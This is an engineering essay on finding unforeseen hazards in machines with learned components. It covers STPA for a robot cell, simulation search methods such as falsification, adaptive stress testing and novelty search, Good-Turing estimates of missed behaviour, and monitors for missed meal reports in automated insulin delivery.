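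The design must therefore let the network's output prevent a start but never permit one on its own. Everyone who enters takes a personal key from the panel, and the controller cannot supply power until all the keys are back. The network is still useful as a second check, for instance when someone climbs the fence without a key. That person could also kneel behind the conveyor, so the manufacturer must place a dummy everywhere a worker might be during a repair and add cameras until the network detects the dummy in every position.

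In the second scenario, the gripper keeps dropping boxes at one point in its cycle, and a technician needs to watch from close by. The network correctly detects that the cell is occupied and keeps the arm off. The technician asks the colleague to select a test setting that ignores the network, and the arm runs its whole program at full speed. This time the sensing works, and the hazard arises because the designers provided no safe way to do the job.

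The arm needs a separate mode for watching it, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out most of the requirements for that mode. Selecting it must disable all other modes. The arm may move only while someone holds down a control, and only under less dangerous conditions than normal. Nothing that happens in front of a sensor may trigger a movement, and the technician must be able to control the arm from where the work is done. The slow hold-to-run control used to program a robot from inside its cell would meet these conditions.

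A single accuracy figure for the network would have hidden the first scenario. Suppose people enter the cell ten times a shift, three shifts a day, 250 days a year, which makes 7,500 entries. In one entry out of 100, a colleague presses reset while someone is still inside. If the network misses one person in 1,000, it fails to prevent

7,500 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.075

of these starts a year, or one in about 13 years. But if the worker is behind the conveyor in a fifth of those cases, the network misses all of them, and the figure is 7,500 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 15 a year. Checking more images before each start does not help, because the worker is hidden in every one.

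### How STPA compares with other methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. The analyst usually scores each possible failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. In the robot cell, FMEA would deal thoroughly with a broken camera cable or a gate switch stuck closed. An analyst could also enter "reports 'empty' when someone is inside" as a failure of the network, but the second scenario has no failed part to start from. FMEA is still useful, for instance for exposing a dependence on a single sensor like that of MCAS.

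There is limited but encouraging evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment in 2015 in which 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, and they found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. However, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on one car collision avoidance system and concluded that the two methods delivered similar results.

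Neither comparison could show which method would have prevented more accidents, because nobody had a complete list of the real hazards. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, ran a better test, one with a known right answer. It had specialists apply several methods to a nuclear plant design that, unknown to them, had already had a real accident. Leveson and Thomas report in their 2018 STPA handbook that only the STPA analysts found the accident scenario. However, the test covers a single accident, and the people reporting the result developed STPA. A manufacturer has good reason to use STPA alongside FMEA rather than as a replacement for it.

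### Language models as assistants

STPA produces long tables, and in 2023 Qi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could fill them in for a car's automatic emergency brake. They compared three ways of working, ranging from a single request to a repeated exchange between human experts and the model. The model's analysis was too unreliable without expert intervention. More exchanges tended to give better results, and experts who used the model carefully could do better than experts alone. In the same year, Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, rated its answers, and concluded that it might be useful to human analysts.

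Current models are far more capable than those tested, so these results can't indicate how many hazards a model would miss today. The test designs are still instructive because in both, a person judged the answers.

Invented hazards and missed ones cause different problems. Suppose a cell has 50 real hazards, the analysts find 35, and a model lists 60, 30 real and 30 invented. If the model is as likely to find a hazard that the analysts missed as any other, it adds 15 × 30/50 = 9 new ones. Rejecting the invented ones at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, which is worthwhile for nine real hazards. But if the model tends to miss the same hazards as the analysts, it may add only one or two, while the longer list makes the analysis seem nearly complete.

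Such overlap is likely for hazards that depend on the site. A model can draw on accident reports and manuals worldwide, and it will probably suggest a worker hidden behind a conveyor. But it cannot account for controllers that hang on the far side of the cell in one plant, as they did in the Michigan accident, unless somebody supplies that information. Models are therefore most useful for challenging a list analysts have already made, and the analysts should give them maintenance logs and photographs of the site as well as the design documents.

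### Hazards that nobody imagines

With all of these methods, analysts can list only what they think of or a model generates. Harel (2026) makes this objection to STPA in *STPD*. He argues that the method relies on engineers identifying the dangerous scenarios during design, that the number of possible states grows exponentially, and that AI components change their behaviour after release. One of his examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery of a conventional GPS device, which then reset and changed the target coordinates to its own position. The device was working, but its mode no longer matched the operation.

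STPA partly addresses this problem because it does not require analysts to go through every state. With five commands and four kinds of unsafe command, they have 20 questions to answer, whether the cell has ten relevant conditions or a hundred. Asking "When would it be dangerous to restore power?" is also more productive than asking "What could go wrong?", and could have led analysts to the GPS reset. The exponential growth remains, however, because analysts still have to think of the conditions that make each command unsafe, and the method does not show which ones they have left out.

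Watching people work can supply some of those conditions. An observer who spends a week beside the cell, including night shifts, will see why people go in. The results also give a rough measure of what is missing, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next event is of a kind not seen before is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

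If observers record 1,000 entries into the fenced area and 12 of the reasons occur only once, about 1.2% of the next entries will be for a new reason. At 30 entries a day, a new reason will appear roughly every three days. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that people behave normally while being watched. The second assumption is doubtful because people who usually climb the fence may not do so in front of an observer.

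Operators can report things an observer would not see, such as which alarms everyone ignores and which repairs cannot be done with the power off, if they won't be punished for it. They can also correct the designers' understanding of the job if they take part in the analysis. But their experience covers only the old machine and past events, so for a new robot that takes spoken requests, a trial in which workers can ask for whatever they like would probably reveal more than interviews.

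The remaining reply is to continue the analysis after release. Harel proposes that the system itself check during operation whether its design assumptions still hold, and switch to a restricted safe mode when the situation fits none of its defined scenarios. This is a sensible addition to STPA, but his objection still applies. Somebody has to define the scenarios, the signs that a situation lies outside them, and what counts as safe. Stopping was the wrong response for a taxi in the middle of a street and for a gripper holding a loose wrench. A less ambitious version is to record the assumptions from the analysis, such as "nobody works behind the conveyor", name a person responsible for each, and review them after every near miss.

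### Approving a machine that changes

Updating the analysis often leads to updating the machine, and the original approval may no longer hold. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and if it makes certain further protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again.

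The conditions for a substantial modification suit a factory that installs a stronger motor better than a company that retrains a neural network every month. Planned retraining does not count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer foresaw it. An unplanned update that makes the network worse may not count either, if the remedy is to restore the old version rather than add a guard.

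An update can also appear to be an improvement when it is more dangerous for the people most at risk. Suppose that 95% of the test images show people standing and 5% show them kneeling:

| People missed per 1,000 images | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 3 | 1 |
| Kneeling | 20 | 40 |
| All test images | 3.85 | 2.95 |

The average improves by almost a quarter, but the network misses twice as many kneeling people, most of whom are doing maintenance. A manufacturer can catch this by keeping a separate test for each scenario in the hazard analysis and rejecting any version that does worse on one of them. The network should stay frozen between updates, because one that keeps learning in service could change in this way between two tests.

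Requiring a full outside assessment for every update would delay corrections and give manufacturers a reason to leave known weaknesses alone, even though it seems safer. The AI Act already creates a similar incentive. Under the European Union's omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. A company could therefore avoid the duties for years by not improving the design. It would be better for the assessor to approve the tests and limits for future updates in advance, and to require a new assessment only when an update falls outside them.

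None of these rules applies when only the machine's use changes. If the factory moves a shelf into the cell, switches to larger boxes or cuts the maintenance team from two people to one, the network's software stays the same, but the assumptions behind its approval may no longer be true. Employers have a legal duty to assess risks, but they often do not know what the manufacturer assumed about camera views or staffing. The manufacturer should therefore list those assumptions in the instructions, in terms that a shift supervisor can check.

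## Searching simulations for behaviour nobody specified

Analysts can look for hazards they have not imagined by running a simulated machine thousands of times and letting a program choose the conditions of each run. Most of these programs search for conditions that make the machine break a written rule. A newer kind searches for behaviour that has not appeared in earlier runs, whether or not it breaks a rule. Researchers have tested these programs mainly on conventional automation, and occasionally on small neural-network controllers.

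### Scoring how close a run comes to breaking a rule

Falsification is the search for a run that breaks a written rule. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. One example, from a widely used benchmark, is "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120". The benchmark is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, and its inputs are the throttle and the brake.

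A plain yes or no would not tell the search program whether it was getting warmer, so the logic also gives each run a number, called its robustness. For a rule that must always hold, this is the smallest margin at any time in the window:

score = min (120 − speed at time t), for t from 0 to 20 seconds

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through two runs of a car whose speed must stay below 120. In the first, the throttle is fully open for about 17 seconds and then closes. The car reaches 82.5 after 8.3 seconds, a margin of 37.5, and peaks at 119.6 after 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. The score is the smallest margin during the run, so this run scores 0.4. In the second, the throttle stays fully open, the car reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.2. A negative score means the run broke the rule. If a rule requires something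 to happen at least once, the score is the largest margin instead.

The search program changes the inputs and reruns the simulation until the score falls below zero. How much it improves on random testing depends on the rule. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual competition. Random inputs never broke the speed rule in ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each, but they broke a rule about the same car's engine speed after eight runs on average.

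Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to choose the inputs. It came first or joint first on 14 of 21 rules against the best tools from the 2025 competition, and found inputs that broke the speed rule on its first run in all ten attempts. The signal names explain much of this success. A smaller model needed 25 runs on average when the inputs were identified only by number, but 1.4 when it was told which were the throttle and brake. The gearbox benchmark is also older than the models, so it may have been in their training data. The advantage disappeared where the names gave little help. For a neural network that positions a magnet, GPT-5 mini found a violation in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 runs, while random inputs needed 39 runs on average. It also failed on two rules about gears, where most small changes to the inputs leave the score unchanged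 because a gear is a whole number.

### The most likely route to a collision

The simulation run with the worst score may be one that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable route to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. ACAS X does not learn in flight. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

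The program used reinforcement learning to choose how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It received a large reward for a near collision, and otherwise lost points according to how far apart the aircraft had stayed. At each step it also received the logarithm of the chosen manoeuvre's probability, taken from a statistical model of US radar data. Unusual manoeuvres had lower probabilities, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program favoured chains of fairly ordinary events.

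Lee and colleagues' search of simulated encounters between aircraft using the collision avoidance system ACAS X found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These figures don't measure the risk of collision, because Lee and colleagues deliberately started the aircraft in positions likely to cause trouble. In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot followed an instruction to climb when already below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X coordinated the aircraft in pairs, the messages conflicted, and all three aircraft received the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

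Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Out of 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. A manufacturer could use the same method to find where an updated neural network does worse than the old version.

The simulated pilots always obeyed, after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise. The search therefore could not find a collision caused by a pilot who ignored or misunderstood an instruction. Flight tests can expose some of what a simulator leaves out. Flight tests of the ACAS Xa version included a nine-month evaluation across the United States, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

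Falsification and adaptive stress testing both require someone to define the danger first, for example as a speed limit or a minimum distance. A search with only those rules would miss a line of stationary taxis, because they are neither speeding nor colliding.

### Looking for new sequences of modes

*Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Wehbe and Bak, 2025) describes a search method that does not need a rule specifying which behaviour to look for. The method aims to find as many different mode sequences as possible in a fixed number of runs. A mode sequence lists the machine's modes in the order they occur, so the simulator must output the current mode. In one test system, a sleeve inside a gearbox slides towards a gear. If the two are out of line, the sleeve bounces off a tooth and slides forward again. With 1 for a bounce off the lower tooth, 2 for a bounce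 off the upper tooth and 3 for success, a run might produce 2, 1, 1, 3.

To avoid repeating familiar behaviour, Wehbe and Bak assume that if two sets of inputs produce the same sequence, everything on a straight line between them does too. Mathematicians call a region with this property convex. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the simulator with random inputs and record the sequence.
2. Group the inputs that produced the same sequence, and draw the smallest convex shape around each group.
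3. Choose new inputs outside all the shapes.
4. Run the simulator. If the sequence is new, start a new group. Otherwise, add the inputs to the existing group, which enlarges its shape.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the allotted runs are used up.

Wehbe and Bak tried two algorithms for choosing the new inputs. Convex rejection sampling picks inputs at random and discards any that fall inside a shape. Region distance maximisation searches for the inputs farthest from every shape.

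A hypothetical warehouse cart shows how rejection sampling and distance maximisation differ. Each test is a point on a square map, with the cart's starting speed along the bottom, from 0 to 2 metres per second, and its load up the side, from 0 to 100 kilograms. The program has tried 0.2 metres per second with 10 kilograms, 1.8 with 10, and 0.2 with 90. Each time the cart drove, braked and stopped. The three points form a triangle that covers 32% of the map, and the program will not test anything inside it. Rejection sampling might next choose 1.5 metres per second with 40 kilograms, which is just outside the triangle and will probably add little. Distance maximisation chooses the far corner, 2 metres per second with 100 kilograms, where the cart skids before it stops.

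Suppose that at 0.6 metres per second with 40 kilograms, the load starts to sway, and the cart brakes, releases and brakes again. Neither algorithm will test that point because it is inside the triangle. Wehbe and Bak acknowledge that real systems are unlikely to satisfy the assumption strictly, and suggest occasionally testing points inside the known shapes as a safeguard.

Even so, the gains over random testing were large on some systems. In the navigation benchmarks, such as NAV 10, an object moves across a grid in which each cell steers it towards a set velocity, and the sequence is the list of cells it enters.

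| Simulated system | Distance maximisation | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NAV 10 | Over 136 sequences in 5,000 runs | Fewer than half as many in 100,000 runs |
| Gearbox sleeve | 30 sequences in about 516 runs | About 4,358 runs for 30 sequences |
| Car with automatic gearbox | 17 combinations of results in about 232 runs | About 531 runs for 17 combinations |

Across 16 navigation benchmarks, distance maximisation was on average 6.24 times as fast as random testing, and rejection sampling was 2.63 times as fast. Much of the average for distance maximisation comes from NAV 10, where the speed-up was 36. The median was about 3.6 and the lowest was 1.4. The NAV 10 figure is an underestimate because it covers only the first 57 of 136 sequences. One attempt to find all 136 by random testing took several days and more than 800,000 runs.

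These factors include only simulator runs, not the time spent choosing inputs, so the method is most attractive when each run is slow. Enclosing a region also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. A box has 4 corners in two dimensions but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten. With ten or more inputs, rejection sampling was hardly better than chance, though distance maximisation still helped.

The car experiment relied more on written rules than the others did. Wehbe and Bak checked each run against 13 safety rules instead of listing gears, and treated every new pattern of passes and failures as a new behaviour. The search could find unexpected combinations of violations, but not dangers that the 13 rules didn't cover.

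### Whether rare behaviour is worth an engineer's time

Wehbe and Bak hypothesise that rare sequences are often the most interesting to a designer. They did not test this, for instance by asking engineers to review the sequences or counting the faults among them. Their examples give mixed support. In the gearbox, each bounce adds to the total impact, so an unusually long sequence could indicate wear. In a navigation benchmark, the rare behaviour they illustrate is an object leaving its first cell to the right instead of the left, which is not obviously harmful.

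Some indirect evidence supports testing varied inputs. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of image-recognition networks in which choosing varied images found more faults than choosing images to exercise different parts of the network. This does not establish that the rarest behaviour is the most dangerous.

In these experiments, a sequence is rare if it occupies a small part of the input ranges that an engineer chose. The combination of high speed and a heavy load occupies a small part of the cart's ranges, but a warehouse may run the cart that way every Friday. This supports using the method, since random tests would seldom cover conditions that matter in practice.

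A more serious weakness is that a dangerous run can have a common mode sequence. During the San Francisco power cut, a taxi might stop at a dark signal, request confirmation and then proceed, exactly as in a smaller outage. The difference was how long it waited, which a mode sequence doesn't record. Similarly, when the patient exercises after a meal, the pump may pass through its usual modes while glucose falls too far. Engineers could define "waiting for more than a minute" as a separate mode, but they would first have to suspect that long waits mattered.

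The opposite problem is having too many sequences to review. On NAV 24, distance maximisation found about 901 in 5,000 runs, which would take an engineer 75 hours to review at five minutes each. Many might differ only trivially, for instance by one more bounce. But repetition can itself be dangerous. If Boeing had simulated MCAS with a false sensor reading and a pilot who made partial corrections, each further activation would have produced a longer sequence, and the longest would have deserved attention. A practical compromise is to score every sequence against the known safety rules, then have engineers review a varied sample of those that pass.

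None of Wehbe and Bak's test systems contains a learned component or a model of a person. The 2026 competition includes two neural-network controllers, an F-16 and a pacemaker, but no model of how people behave. The throttle and brake inputs of its simulated cars can vary freely within set ranges, whether or not a driver would use them that way.

Extending the method to a robot run by a vision-language-action model would raise further problems. Such a robot has no list of modes, so engineers would have to define some, such as "reaching", "holding" and "released". The simulator must also give the same result for the same inputs, but models like π0 start from random numbers. Fixing those numbers solves this, but the assumption about straight lines then makes little sense for them. It also makes little sense for instructions, since nothing lies halfway between "pepsi" and "Pepsi".

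Engineers can sometimes construct the missing list of states from observed behaviour. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) does this for intrusion detection systems. The systems' requirements defined how they should move between "safe", "warning" and "alert", but did not cover two other states, "tending warning" and "tending alert". The study used a model checker, which examines every path through a state machine, to explore what happened from those two states at different traffic levels. This method finds gaps in the requirements without engineers having to write a rule for each one, but only among states that the learned state machine contains.

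### Adding people to the simulation

A simulator can include human actions if engineers give it a model of what people do. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose a Markov chain, which lists actions and the probability that each one follows another. For an insulin pump, the probabilities would come from records of how a patient uses it. The simulator would then run the most probable sequences that earlier tests had not covered.

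Suppose the records show that the patient takes the prescribed dose after 90% of meals and forgets it after 10%, and in either case exercises straight afterwards 5% of the time. With three meals a day, the chain gives:

| After the meal | Probability | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, then rest | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | More than twice a day |
| No dose, then rest | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | About every 4 days |
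| Dose, then exercise | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | About every 7 days |
| No dose, then exercise | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | About every 67 days |
| Dose, then sauna | 0, because the records contain no sauna | Never |

Putting likely behaviour first is a good way to choose among a very large number of possible action sequences. Exercise after a dose appears third in the list, and a designer who had left it out would learn that it happens every week. But the chain gives no probability to an action it does not contain, such as using a sauna. That omission matters because heat speeds up the absorption of insulin. Engineers could reserve a small probability for unrecorded actions, but the simulator cannot run such an action until somebody specifies what it is and how it affects the body.

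Ngabonziza and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest that experts write rules about behaviour, classify them as common or rare using the usage data, and favour the rare ones when looking for critical cases. This would prioritise known but infrequent behaviour, though it still depends on what the experts can imagine. The paper is a proposal and reports no test of how many dangerous cases the chain would find, although it cites earlier work on mobile health systems.

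A simple chain also leaves out the patient's history. The chance of exercise is the same after every dose, even if the patient had a frightening fall in glucose the day before and would now stay at home. Engineers can add "recently had low glucose" to each state, but every addition multiplies the number of probabilities they must estimate. The records may also become outdated because people change their habits when they get a new machine.

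### Estimating what the runs have missed

After thousands of runs, engineers need to know how likely the next one is to show something new. The Good–Turing estimate, which works for observations of people entering a robot cell, also works for simulations. If 10,000 random runs produce 12 mode sequences exactly once, the chance that the next run produces an unseen sequence is about

12 / 10,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

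That is one new sequence in roughly 830 runs. It says nothing about whether the new sequence would be dangerous.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of altered inputs to software and checks for crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing program, 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After another 12 hours, it was below one in a million.

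The number of missing behaviours is a different quantity, and *STADS* estimates it with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. In large samples it is approximately

missing kinds ≈ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

If 6 sequences had occurred exactly twice in the 10,000 runs, the estimated minimum number of sequences not yet seen would be 12² / (2 × 6) = 12. There could be thousands more, each so rare that together they hardly affect the 0.12%.

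A learned component may need more than one example of a situation to handle it reliably, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations that occur in the data fewer times than a chosen minimum. An engineer could use it to estimate how often a robot will encounter kinds of scenes that have too few examples in the data, or none.

A separate calculation, the rule of three, applies when the event has a name but has never happened. If it occurs at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below r need enough hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

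e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3 / r

The limit for a hazardous failure on an airliner is one in ten million flight hours, or r = 10⁻⁷. Supporting that figure takes 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without an event, which is over 3,400 years for one machine running continuously. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, could complete 30 million hours in 125 days, but the result would describe the simulated machine rather than a real one.

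### When the estimates fail

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and come from the conditions the engineers want to draw a conclusion about. They also assume that the machine stays the same, so hours logged before a software update can be poor evidence about the machine after it. The rule of three also assumes that somebody can recognise the event when it happens.

Directed search deliberately violates these assumptions. Distance maximisation avoids familiar regions, so sequences seen once may be much more common in its results than in random runs, while behaviour hidden inside a supposedly convex region never appears. Dividing one count by the other therefore no longer gives a useful estimate. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that use earlier findings to choose their next inputs. They found that the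 usual estimators substantially understated the remaining risk, and that engineers who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach their target. The simplest solution is to use directed search to find problems and a separate set of random runs to estimate what remains.

Random runs can also give a misleading estimate if each one depends on the last. Suppose a robot's working day is divided into minutes and each minute counts as a run. The robot may spend an hour on one task, so every behaviour appears many times and almost none appears only once. The estimate is then close to zero even if the robot has hundreds of tasks it has not yet started. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that for some slowly changing processes, this error persists however long the observation lasts. Starting each run afresh avoids the problem.

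An incomplete simulator is harder to correct. *STADS* points out that its statistics hold only for inputs its generator can produce. Suppose that 1% of a machine's time in service involves something missing from the simulator, such as a sauna or a city-wide power cut, and that each such occasion leads to new behaviour. The chance of meeting something new is then

0.99 × 0.0012 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

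or about nine times the 0.12% from the simulation. Further runs would lower the 0.12% but leave the 1% untouched. The simulation cannot supply that 1% either, so engineers have to estimate it from records of real use.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) estimate this probability from the defects that users meet during a trial, which gives more weight to defects that affect more people. If 1,000 independent encounters include 5 defects that occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect is about 0.5%. They call this figure an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 57% of runs. A manufacturer should therefore add a margin, and should also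 recruit trial users who resemble the eventual customers. The trial records must show what happened to each user, because a list with one entry per defect would make every defect look as though it had occurred once.

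## Automated insulin delivery: detecting use the controller was not told about

Some unforeseen uses will get past both hazard analysis and simulation, so researchers also try to detect them while a machine is in service. They have done much of this work on automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Patients wear the device day and night without supervision, so it is exposed to a wide range of ordinary behaviour. Physiologists have spent decades studying equations that describe the body's response to insulin, and researchers can test their ideas on a patient simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts. Most controllers in these studies are conventional automation, but the detectors often contain neural networks.

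### The loop and its premise

In the system that Ngabonziza and colleagues studied, software on a phone runs a control loop between the glucose sensor and insulin pump every five minutes. It predicts the user's glucose level and calculates small insulin doses that should bring the level back towards a target zone of 90 to 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) during the day.

Small doses cannot keep up with a meal because insulin injected under the skin takes time to act. The patient therefore enters the carbohydrates in a calculator before eating and tells the pump to give a larger dose. The controller is designed on the assumption that the patient will do this. Without a report, it can detect a meal only from the rise in glucose. Such systems work best overnight, when patients are not eating or exercising, according to UVA Health's *AI, Full Automation Could Expand Artificial Pancreas to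 More Diabetes Patients*.

Simple arithmetic shows how the premise can fail. Suppose a meal raises a patient's glucose by 150 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL, and the patient starts at 120 mg/dL.

| What happens | Effect of food | Effect of insulin | Glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports the meal and takes 3 units | +150 | −150 | 120 |
| Patient doesn't report it, and automatic doses supply 1.5 units | +150 | −75 | 195 |
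| Patient then notices and takes the full 3 units as well | +150 | −225 | 45 |
| Patient reports the meal, then exercises hard, and each unit works 50% more strongly | +150 | −225 | 45 |

A reading below 54 is dangerously low and can cause confusion or unconsciousness. High glucose usually does damage over years, though a prolonged lack of insulin can become an emergency within hours. The late dose in the third row is less likely if the patient uses a calculator that subtracts insulin still active in the body. The patient in the last row followed the instructions and has no comparable protection.

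Ngabonziza and colleagues also report that patients in everyday use spend a lot of time with high glucose after meals, in proportion to how much they eat. They suggest that this happens because the tests left out some use cases. Injected insulin acts slowly, though, which could explain the same pattern even if patients report every meal.

### Systems that no longer need meal reports

By 2026 the premise no longer applied to every system. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval in January for an algorithm that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor insulin before meals. mylife Diabetes Care (2026), which sells the matching equipment, introduced it in March as CamAPS Liberty, a mode that patients switch on in an existing phone app. The mode is not for use during pregnancy or by children under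 13 (mylife Diabetes Care, *CamAPS Liberty*).

It is less clear whether people in the United States can use DBLG2, a French system, without reporting meals. The FDA (2025) cleared it in December 2025, and the first announcement from its maker, Diabeloop, described meal reports as no longer mandatory. In March, Diabeloop (2026) reworded the announcement "to more precisely reflect the FDA-cleared Intended Use". For Europe, Diabeloop still describes the reports as optional, adding that they may improve control. Users of the iLet pump choose small, medium or large instead of counting carbohydrates, according to the FDA, so they still have to report meals. Insulet is testing a system without meal reports for type 2 diabetes and plans to apply for clearance in 2027, MedTech Dive reports.

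Glucose control is somewhat worse when users don't report meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a trial of another new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults. They spent 82.3% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL when they reported every meal and 73.8% when they reported none, a difference of about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL was 0.2% to 0.3% in both cases. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, so the difference may be larger in other patients.

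Exercise remains the harder problem. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, summarises an October 2026 consensus on what "fully closed-loop" should mean. Every such system must work without requiring users to report meals or activity, but only the highest class must pass an exercise test, which HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) calls somewhat aspirational. The test is 30 minutes of moderate exercise after two hours without carbohydrates, which keeps active insulin low. It therefore leaves out the most dangerous combination, exercise straight after a meal dose.

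Systems like CamAPS Liberty are designed to handle unreported meals. But a blocked tube also makes glucose rise, so these systems may respond to a blockage by sending more insulin into it.

### The missed-meal experiment

Many patients still use systems that need reports, so a monitor that notices a missing one would help them. In January 2026 Ngabonziza and colleagues published an attempt to build such a monitor from the records of an earlier trial. Twelve patients had completed the trial, and five of them had enough recorded snacks without a meal dose, 55 in all. The experiment had three steps:

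1. For each snack, the researchers cut out the glucose and insulin records from half an hour before it to two hours after. For comparison, they took the next two and a half hours.
2. They turned the records into square greyscale images, in which each pixel relates glucose at one time to insulin at another. The formula for the pixels comes from a standard measure of insulin sensitivity.
3. They trained a small image-recognition network for each patient to tell the two kinds of image apart.

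Accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A vision transformer, a more elaborate type of network, did no better for any patient and much worse for some.

Even these modest figures may be too high. The 55 snacks produced 1,555 images of each kind, or about 28 per snack. Ngabonziza and colleagues mention a 30% split between training and testing, but not whether they kept all the images from one snack on the same side. If they divided the images at random, the chance that 28 images from one snack all landed on the same side is

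0.7²⁸ + 0.3²⁸ ≈ 0.00005

Nearly every snack would then appear in both sets, so the network could score well by recognising an afternoon it had already seen, yet be no more accurate than guessing on a new snack.

Splitting by snack would solve this problem but leave few independent test cases. With 30% of the snacks held out, the test set would contain 16 or 17 snacks and as many comparison periods, or about 33 cases. An accuracy of 0.64 on 33 cases has a margin of error of about 0.16 in either direction, so it would still be compatible with guessing.

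The comparison periods are also a weak choice because they always follow a snack. The network may have learned to tell rising glucose from falling glucose, which would not help it distinguish a missed report from a meal with the correct dose. A stronger test would include reported meals and hours without food.

### Recovering the patient's equations

A monitor can instead look for a change in how the patient responds to insulin, which requires no examples of missed meals or other specific events. Engineers first choose equations to model the patient and estimate the coefficients from data recorded while the system was working as approved. During use, the monitor re-estimates the coefficients from each new stretch of data and raises an alarm if they differ too much from the approved ones. Comparing a system in use with its approved model is called conformance checking.

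One common choice is the Bergman minimal model. In the simplified form that the insulin studies use, glucose changes at the rate

dG/dt = −G_b × X − p₃ × G + u/V

G and X are the changes in glucose and in active insulin since the start, and u is the rate at which glucose arrives from food. The coefficient G_b determines how strongly insulin lowers glucose, p₃ determines how quickly glucose returns to its starting level without extra insulin, and V determines how much a given amount of food raises glucose. Two more equations describe how insulin gets from the pump to the tissue. The sensor measures only glucose, so the method has to infer the amount of active insulin.

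In an invented example with a single coefficient, the monitor compares the patient's glucose before a small correction dose with glucose four hours later, on evenings when the patient eats nothing after the dose. The normal ranges are 70 to 180 mg/dL for glucose and up to 2.5 units for the dose.

| Period | Glucose before | Dose | Glucose after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 150 | 1.0 | 102 | 48 |
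| Approved | 170 | 1.6 | 89 | 81 |
| Approved | 175 | 2.0 | 76 | 99 |
| Later | 150 | 1.0 | 123 | 27 |
| Later | 170 | 1.6 | 132 | 38 |
| Later | 175 | 2.0 | 124 | 51 |

If the drop equals a coefficient S times the dose, the least-squares estimate of S is

S = Σ(dose × drop) / Σ(dose²)

This gives 375.6 / 7.56 ≈ 49.7 for the approved period and 189.8 / 7.56 ≈ 25.1 for the later one. A unit of insulin now has about half its usual effect, but a monitor that checks each signal separately would raise no alarm because every reading and dose is within its normal range.

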